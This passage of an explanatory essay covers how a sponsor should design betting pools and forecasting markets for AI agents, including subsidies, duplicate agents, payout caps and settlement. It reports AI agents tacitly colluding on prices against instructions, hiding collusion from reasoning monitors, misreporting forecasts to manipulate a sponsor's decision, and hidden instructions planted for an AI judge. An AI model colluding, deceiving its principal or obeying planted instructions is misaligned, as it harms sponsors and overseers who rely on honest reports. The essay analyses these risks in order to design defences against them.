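independent forecasters. For ten agents this is about 1.4, and adding more can never raise it above 1/0.7 = 1.43. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent. The difference is within the margin of error, but the market clearly gained little from having ten traders. Markets with 5, 20 and 40 agents did no better.

Part of the similarity came from training models to give answers that people prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation between errors from 0.56 to 0.80. Mixing models lowered the average correlation, from 0.68 between copies of the same model to 0.40 between different models. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

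*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four different models against a bookmaker. The models made similar predictions, and none beat the market, although they differed in calibration and in how they managed their bets.

A betting pool can't correct mistakes that all its bettors share, because no wealth moves between agents who bet the same way. If their bets differ only by chance, wealth still moves between them, but this doesn't make the price more accurate.

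Copies are much more useful when they have different information and bet at the right times. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) gave medical questions to several copies of one model and showed the relevant research abstract to only one, chosen at random each time. A small network attached to each copy learned from past payments how much to stake. The payment rule compared each copy's score with those of the others and charged extra for large stakes, so the best stake was proportional to the copy's expected advantage.

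The copies learned to stake a lot when they had the abstract and almost nothing when they didn't. With eight copies, a forecast weighted by their stakes was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for a simple average. A single copy that always had the abstract was right 88 per cent of the time, so the weighted forecast was nearly as accurate, without anyone telling the operator which copies had the abstract.

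Weighting the copies by their learned stakes also made the combined forecast much better than a simple average when better information made the informed copy less certain. This was tested on a set of artificial forecasting questions in which the evidence often moved the correct probabilities closer to even. Giving more weight to confident copies made the forecast worse than a simple average, because the copies without evidence were the most confident.

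Luo and colleagues trained the stakes separately from the forecasts, using many questions with known answers. Qian's agents had no such training, and their stakes came from the same unreliable process as the rest of their answers. The new payment rule doesn't create a zero-sum pool, so the operator may have to cover a limited loss.

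## Choosing the rules of a pool that pays AI agents for information

Suppose a company wants to know whether a rival will launch a product this year, and invites AI agents from several developers to bet on it. As the pool's sponsor, the company writes the rules. It can keep the pool zero-sum and spend nothing, or put in money for the agents to win.

### Why somebody has to lose

A pool that costs the sponsor nothing must attract agents who expect to win each other's money. The no-trade theorem makes that difficult, as it would at a racetrack if nobody enjoyed betting. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, prove it for traders who have no other reason to trade and who agree on how to interpret evidence. Suppose these traders receive private information, and it is common knowledge that all of them will accept a trade. Then none of them can expect to gain from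 it. (A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

Their example has two bettors, here Ann and Ben, and five possible situations:

| Situation | How likely | Chance of the event | What Ann knows | What Ben knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | It is 1 or 2 | It is 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | It is 1 or 2 | It is 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | It is 3 or 4 | It is 2 or 3 |
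| 4 | 20% | 75% | It is 3 or 4 | It is 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | It is 5 | It is 4 or 5 |

Ben will pay Ann 1 if the event happens, and she will pay him 1 if it doesn't. In situation 3, Ann gives the event a probability of 2/3 and Ben gives it 1/3, so both seem to have a good bet. But each can learn from the other's willingness to accept:

1. In situation 1, Ben would know that the event was 80 per cent likely and refuse. If Ann knew only that it was 1 or 2 and Ben accepted, it would have to be 2, which is bad for her. So she refuses whenever she knows it is 1 or 2.
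2. In situation 5, Ann would refuse. By the same reasoning, Ben refuses whenever he knows it is 4 or 5.
3. In situation 3, Ann can therefore rule out 4, because Ben would refuse there. The event has a 50 per cent chance, and neither of them expects to gain.

Any takeout or dislike of risk is then enough to stop the bet. Language-model agents often fail at this kind of reasoning, as they did in Galanis's hardest markets, so some would bet anyway. But the less informed agents would lose on average, and their owners would eventually withdraw them.

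Even if enough agents stayed, a very accurate price would remove the reward for research. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) consider traders who can pay to learn something about an asset's return. If the price revealed everything these traders learned, others could get the information for free, and nobody would pay. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing and someone would gain by paying, so no equilibrium exists.

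Their model avoids this paradox by adding random changes in the asset's supply, so prices reveal only part of what the informed traders know. Traders then buy information until the informed and the uninformed are equally well off after costs. A sponsor can have a similar effect by betting in its own pool without any information, so that informed agents can win money from it.

### What the sponsor gets for its money

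Suppose the sponsor stakes 50 on each side of a yes-or-no question, and an agent that knows the answer stakes 10 on it. The pool is 110, with 60 on the true side. The agent gets back 18.33, a profit of 8.33, which comes from the sponsor. An agent that staked 10 on one side without any information would expect to lose 0.83, so the subsidy doesn't reward uninformed bets.

Now add an exact copy of the informed agent, which also stakes 10. Each agent earns 7.14, and the sponsor pays 14.29 for the same information. More copies raise the bill further:

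| Informed agents, staking 10 each | Price of the true outcome | Each agent's profit | Sponsor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 7.14 | 14.29 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 5.00 | 25.00 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 40.00 |

The sponsor can never lose more than 50. The price also improves, but only because more money backs the same fact.

The pool is already sybil-proof, meaning that an agent gains nothing by splitting its stake between accounts. An agent with 20 to stake earns 14.29 whether it uses one account or two. This doesn't solve the problem of copying, because a copy brings new money into the pool. It also makes the problem harder to fix, because a sybil-proof rule must treat two accounts with the same view exactly like one account with their combined stake, so it can't pay the second account less for being a copy. If the sponsor limits each account to 10, the pool is no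 longer sybil-proof, since an agent with 20 can earn 14.29 with two accounts but only 8.33 with one.

Copies also waste research. Suppose finding the answer costs 5, and each agent can stake 10. Agents have a reason to enter until there are five, when each one's profit from the pool just covers its research cost. The sponsor then pays 25 for an answer that one agent could have found for 5.

A bigger subsidy makes this worse. With 100 on each side, ten agents do the same research and the sponsor loses 50. With 10 on each side, one agent enters and the sponsor loses 5, but the price is 0.67 in both cases. Grossman and Stiglitz found a similar effect in their model, where extra noise attracts just enough informed traders to leave the price as informative as before. Cheaper research does improve the price, which would settle at 0.83 in the seeded pool if research cost 2 instead of 5.

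All this assumes that the agents would discover the same thing. If they would discover different things, a bigger subsidy could buy more information, but the sponsor may not know in advance which will happen.

### Who pays for a copy

A sponsor can protect itself by paying for improvement in its forecast instead of adding to the stakes. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) describes a market in which the sponsor posts its own forecast and the rate it will pay for each unit of improvement. Sellers submit forecasts with wagers, compete for each other's money and share the sponsor's payment according to their contributions.

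If a copy of an agent leaves the combined forecast unchanged, the client pays nothing extra, but the copy takes part of the original agent's reward. If the two split 8.33 equally, neither recovers a research cost of 5, so an agent that expects to have a copy won't do the research. If two agents are identical, a market scoring rule pays only the one that reports first, so they race to finish their research.

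On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the prize money for copies of a bot comes out of competitors' shares. Developers enter bots in tournaments for a share of $175,000 a year, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026). The main tournaments have a fixed pot of $50,000. A bot's *peer score* on a question is the average difference between its log score and those of the other participants, multiplied by 100, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. These scores sum to zero. The bot's share of the pot is proportional to the square of its total score, and a bot with a negative total earns nothing.

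In the spring 2026 tournament, the winning bot's total was 1.45 times that of the bot in tenth place, which gave it a claim on the pot 2.1 times as large. The bots stake nothing, so their developers can lose only what they spend on running them. In announcing the summer tournament, Metaculus (2026) said it also passes on model and search credits from donors, which is one way to make research cheaper without enlarging the prize.

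An extra copy of a bot costs Metaculus nothing, but it can take money from rivals. If only two bots finish with positive totals, and those totals are equal, each gets half the pot. If one developer also enters an exact copy and the totals barely change, that developer gets about two thirds. Metaculus therefore relies on rules about identity. Its *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows one prize-eligible bot per user and requires developers to let staff inspect their code. Its general competition rules disqualify anyone who enters under several identities.

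The tournament produced good forecasts, but most of the bots added nothing to them. Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten leading bots and compared them with those of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots' average score was 1.25 points lower, a difference that chance could explain. In the tournament for the second quarter of 2025, they had trailed by 20 points. Combining more than about ten bots made the forecasts worse, and the combination of all 173 was clearly worse than the best few.

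Numerai, a hedge fund, pays outside developers for models that predict stock returns. They can stake Numerai's cryptocurrency, NMR, on their models. According to Numerai's *Staking* guide, developers earn more NMR when their models score well, and Numerai destroys part or all of their stake when the models score badly. Losers' stakes don't go to the winners, so this is not a parimutuel pool.

One of Numerai's tournaments, Signals, still makes developers' earnings depend on each other. According to Numerai's *Staking* page for Signals, all payments shrink in proportion once total stakes pass 36,000 NMR. If stakes reach 72,000, a model earns or loses half as much for the same score as it would at 36,000, unless it hits a separate cap. Extra copies of a model then reduce everyone's earnings instead of steadily increasing Numerai's bill.

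Numerai also pays extra for information it doesn't already have. Since November 2026, its main tournament has calculated returns from 8 times a model's correlation score plus 32 times its contribution to the fund's combined forecast. If two models both have a correlation score of 0.01, but one has a contribution score of 0.005 and the other has zero, the first earns 24 per cent of its stake and the second earns 8 per cent.

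### Caps, floors and second chances

In Qian's experiment, a single bad bet could ruin an agent for good. A sponsor can prevent this by limiting how much an agent risks on each question. Numerai's main tournament has 64 rounds running at once, and Numerai suggests dividing a model's money equally between them. A model that loses its entire stake in one round then loses less than 2 per cent of its money. In Numerai Signals, a model can't gain or lose more than 3.5 per cent of its stake in a round. With that cap, an agent that lost the maximum 40 times in a row would still have 24 per cent of its money.

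Caps also slow the flow of money to better forecasters, but that may be worth accepting because too much concentration can drive away the rest. Until 2024, Metaculus based prizes on the exponential of a forecaster's total score, which works much like wealth in a proportional betting pool. *New Tournament Scoring* notes that with enough questions, an exponential gives all the money to one person. *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* reports that a single user won over 90 per cent of the prize money in some tournaments, which discouraged those who had fallen behind.

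The square is less extreme than an exponential. If one forecaster's average score is twice another's, the first gets four times the prize, whether there are 10 questions or 1,000. With an exponential, the ratio would keep growing with the number of questions.

A sponsor could also set a wealth floor by giving new money to agents that go broke. But free money attracts agents with no information, because in the seeded pool a free stake of 10 on a randomly chosen side returns 9.17 on average. Anyone who could open many accounts would do so, so a floor works only if the sponsor can tell who owns each account.

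### Paying for new evidence

A price doesn't show the evidence behind it, so a sponsor may want to buy that evidence. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market in which traders can report beliefs, evidence or both. AI agents make this difficult because they can produce large amounts of plausible text that adds nothing new.

In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a pre-registered simulation. In each simulated world, a sponsor with a budget of 400 ran markets on up to 60 questions about whether a dataset would come out within 12 days. The budget paid for a monitor that searched for evidence, a market maker that used a market scoring rule, and a reviewer who settled the questions. Ten traders used strong agents, ten used weak ones, and ten traded slowly on private signals alone. Each question had three independent pieces of evidence on average,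 and other outlets repeated each piece about twice.

When the sponsor paid the monitor for every report instead of only for new evidence, the number of wrongly settled questions rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per world, with increases in 34 of the 40 worlds. The monitor forwarded repeated evidence, and the reviewer wasted time on it.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this result is "largely by construction", because the simulation's formulas make repeats profitable and subtract the time spent on them. Paying for new evidence raised the market's overall score only slightly, from 2.62 to 2.71. That score measures how far prices improved on the starting forecasts, minus 0.5 for each wrong settlement. The drop in wrong settlements should have added about 0.7, so the improvement in prices must have shrunk by about 0.6.

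In six of the worlds, two language models, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5, read invented news stories and made the forecasts. When the sponsor paid for new evidence, traders using Sonnet, the stronger model, earned 12.5 more per episode than those using Haiku, and led in all six worlds. When the sponsor paid per report, the gap was 2.9, with a margin of error of 3.9. The rule for buying evidence therefore affected how much more a better agent earned for its owner.

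We can't tell from the simulation why this happened. The repeated stories barely changed either model's accuracy, so the models weren't simply counting the same fact twice. Chen and colleagues collected each model's forecasts once and replayed them under different trading rules, so the agents couldn't adapt to the rules. They call the six worlds a pilot and warn that, because they chose every parameter, the results indicate the direction of effects but not their size in a real market.

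The gain from planning evidence and review together fell from 3.0 to −0.3 as evidence became more useful for settlement. This contradicted another of their predictions, that the gain would rise because good evidence would reduce the need for review.

### When to close and what to show

A fast agent has an advantage if it can watch the other bets and respond last. New York's tracks limit the speed of late bets, but a sponsor that only needs a forecast for itself can hide the bets until the pool closes. Agents then can't copy each other, which protects the reward for research, but they also can't combine what they know. In the merger example, an agent that knew the shareholders' decision wouldn't learn what another knew about the regulator. To let agents use each other's information, the sponsor could show the totals and then open a second pool, as Axelrod and colleagues did with their students.

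Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many questions, because copying it would earn a decent score. It ranks the bots in its main tournaments by *spot scores*, which normally count only the forecast in place when the crowd's forecast becomes visible, so copying it afterwards doesn't improve a bot's score.

In a market where the price changes with every trade, speed brings a further advantage because the first trader to react to news gets the old price. *Batch clearing* removes this advantage by collecting orders for a while and filling them all at one price, as a parimutuel pool already does.

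In *The Market Is the Reward*, batch clearing changed the slow traders' average result from a loss of 3.4 to a gain of 9.2 and made prices more accurate. Batch clearing made no difference when only agents traded. With forecasts from the Claude models, it still improved the market's overall score but slightly lowered the slow traders' profit. A sponsor should therefore test a speed rule on the agents that will take part.

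### Agents that bet less together

Agents that collude in a pool would usually bet less. Suppose the sponsor has again put 50 on each side, and two agents know that an event has a 0.8 chance of happening. If they compete, each stakes 43, as in the racetrack example with two large bettors, and the price rises to 0.73. If they collude, they do best to stake 25 each, and the price rises only to 0.67. Their combined expected profit is then about 10 instead of 8, so the sponsor pays more for a less accurate forecast.

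Two copies of one model might do this without communicating. If each correctly expects the other to make the same choice, both will stake 25. Entering agents from different developers may not prevent it, because many developers use the same few models. In a survey reported in *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), 34 of 39 bot developers used a frontier model.

Most of the evidence on collusion between language models comes from simulated sellers. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer, Tosato and colleagues (2026) report that agents tacitly colluded in pricing games even when instructed otherwise. They argue that agents should have to be certified before making market decisions.

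*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) is more reassuring about large groups. Three agents that valued future profits kept prices 36 per cent above the competitive level, compared with 11 per cent for four agents and 3 per cent for five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one still raised prices by 21 per cent. Pairing a language model with an older type of learning algorithm prevented lasting collusion, because the algorithm couldn't interpret the model's pricing signals. This suggests that a sponsor should invite at least five agents that differ in more than size, although sellers' behaviour is only indirect evidence about bettors.

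Reading the agents' reasoning does not reliably reveal collusion. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which the model whose written reasoning most faithfully reflected its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. In another experiment, sellers colluded much more when they could message each other, so it is sensible to keep the agents from doing so.

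### Agents that can change the outcome

An agent that can cause an event can bet on it first. In a pool, the most it can win is what others have staked against the event. With 50 on each side and no other bettors, the agent would lose money by spending more than 50 to cause the event, so a small pool limits the temptation. For events that are harmful or cheap to cause, *The Market Is the Reward* recommends not running a market.

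If the sponsor acts on agents' forecasts, agents can also use them to influence events. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that even a strictly proper scoring rule can reward this kind of manipulation. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, discusses an example in which one plan has a 50 per cent chance of success and a second has 25 per cent. If the agent reports honestly, a sponsor that trusts it picks the first plan, and the agent's expected log score is −0.69. If the agent claims that the first plan has only a 20 per cent chance, the sponsor picks the second. Its result is easier to predict, so the agent's expected score rises to −0.56.

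Hudson's solution scores two or more agents against each other, so that their scores sum to zero. If they predict the second plan equally well, none of them gains from that plan being more predictable. The sponsor also acts on the most optimistic forecast for each plan. One honest agent is then enough to get the first plan chosen, and the liar loses 0.22 points to that agent. Hudson proves that among rules that treat all agents and outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring can give this protection. In a toy simulation, models trained on zero-sum scores didn't learn to manipulate the decision, while models trained on ordinary scores did.

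A seeded pool lacks this protection because the agents can all win money from the sponsor. Two fully informed agents earn 7.14 each when the outcome is certain, but nothing when it is a coin toss that nobody can predict. Both therefore gain if the sponsor chooses the plan with the predictable outcome. The sponsor could instead pay every agent the same fixed fee and make them compete for each other's money, but the fee would also attract agents with no information.

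Hudson's theorem also assumes that all the agents have the same information. An agent that secretly planned to cause an outcome would know more than its rivals and could still profit.

The last weak point is the decision about which outcome occurred. In the first seeded pool, a wrong decision turns the informed agent's profit of 8.33 into a loss of 10. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) considers using language models to make this decision and stresses that a market is only as reliable as its settlement. *Evidence Markets* settles some questions using evidence that traders submit, so the settlement a trader should expect depends partly on the evidence that trader plans to submit.

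*The Market Is the Reward* warns that participants may publish misleading evidence or hide instructions to an AI judge in their documents. It recommends these precautions:

- Define the event and the acceptable sources before betting starts.
- Allow time for people to challenge a proposed decision.
- Keep the judge separate from anyone who profits from the bets.

Metaculus uses fully automated settlement for its MiniBench tournaments, where it expects somewhat noisier results and the pot is only $1,000.

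### When to use fixed rules or no market

Chen and colleagues want learning agents to help run markets, but they recommend a fixed rule if the benefits of a learned one disappear once the sponsor limits what it can do. People can understand, audit and anticipate a fixed rule, whereas a rule that keeps learning may be opaque or easy to exploit.

They think the case for any market is strongest when information is expensive, spread among many participants and likely to be withheld, and weakest when a sponsor can cheaply collect judgments from cooperative contributors. Their simulation didn't compare a market with a simple average or any other way of combining forecasts.

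A sponsor that runs all the agents itself is usually in the second position. It can give the agents different documents and ask for their findings without paying them to compete. A sponsor that needs outside developers has to offer them something, but it can still combine their forecasts without a betting pool. In Metaculus' spring tournament, the forecasts that came close to the professionals' were mostly medians of ten bots' answers, although the prize money had given developers a reason to build the bots.
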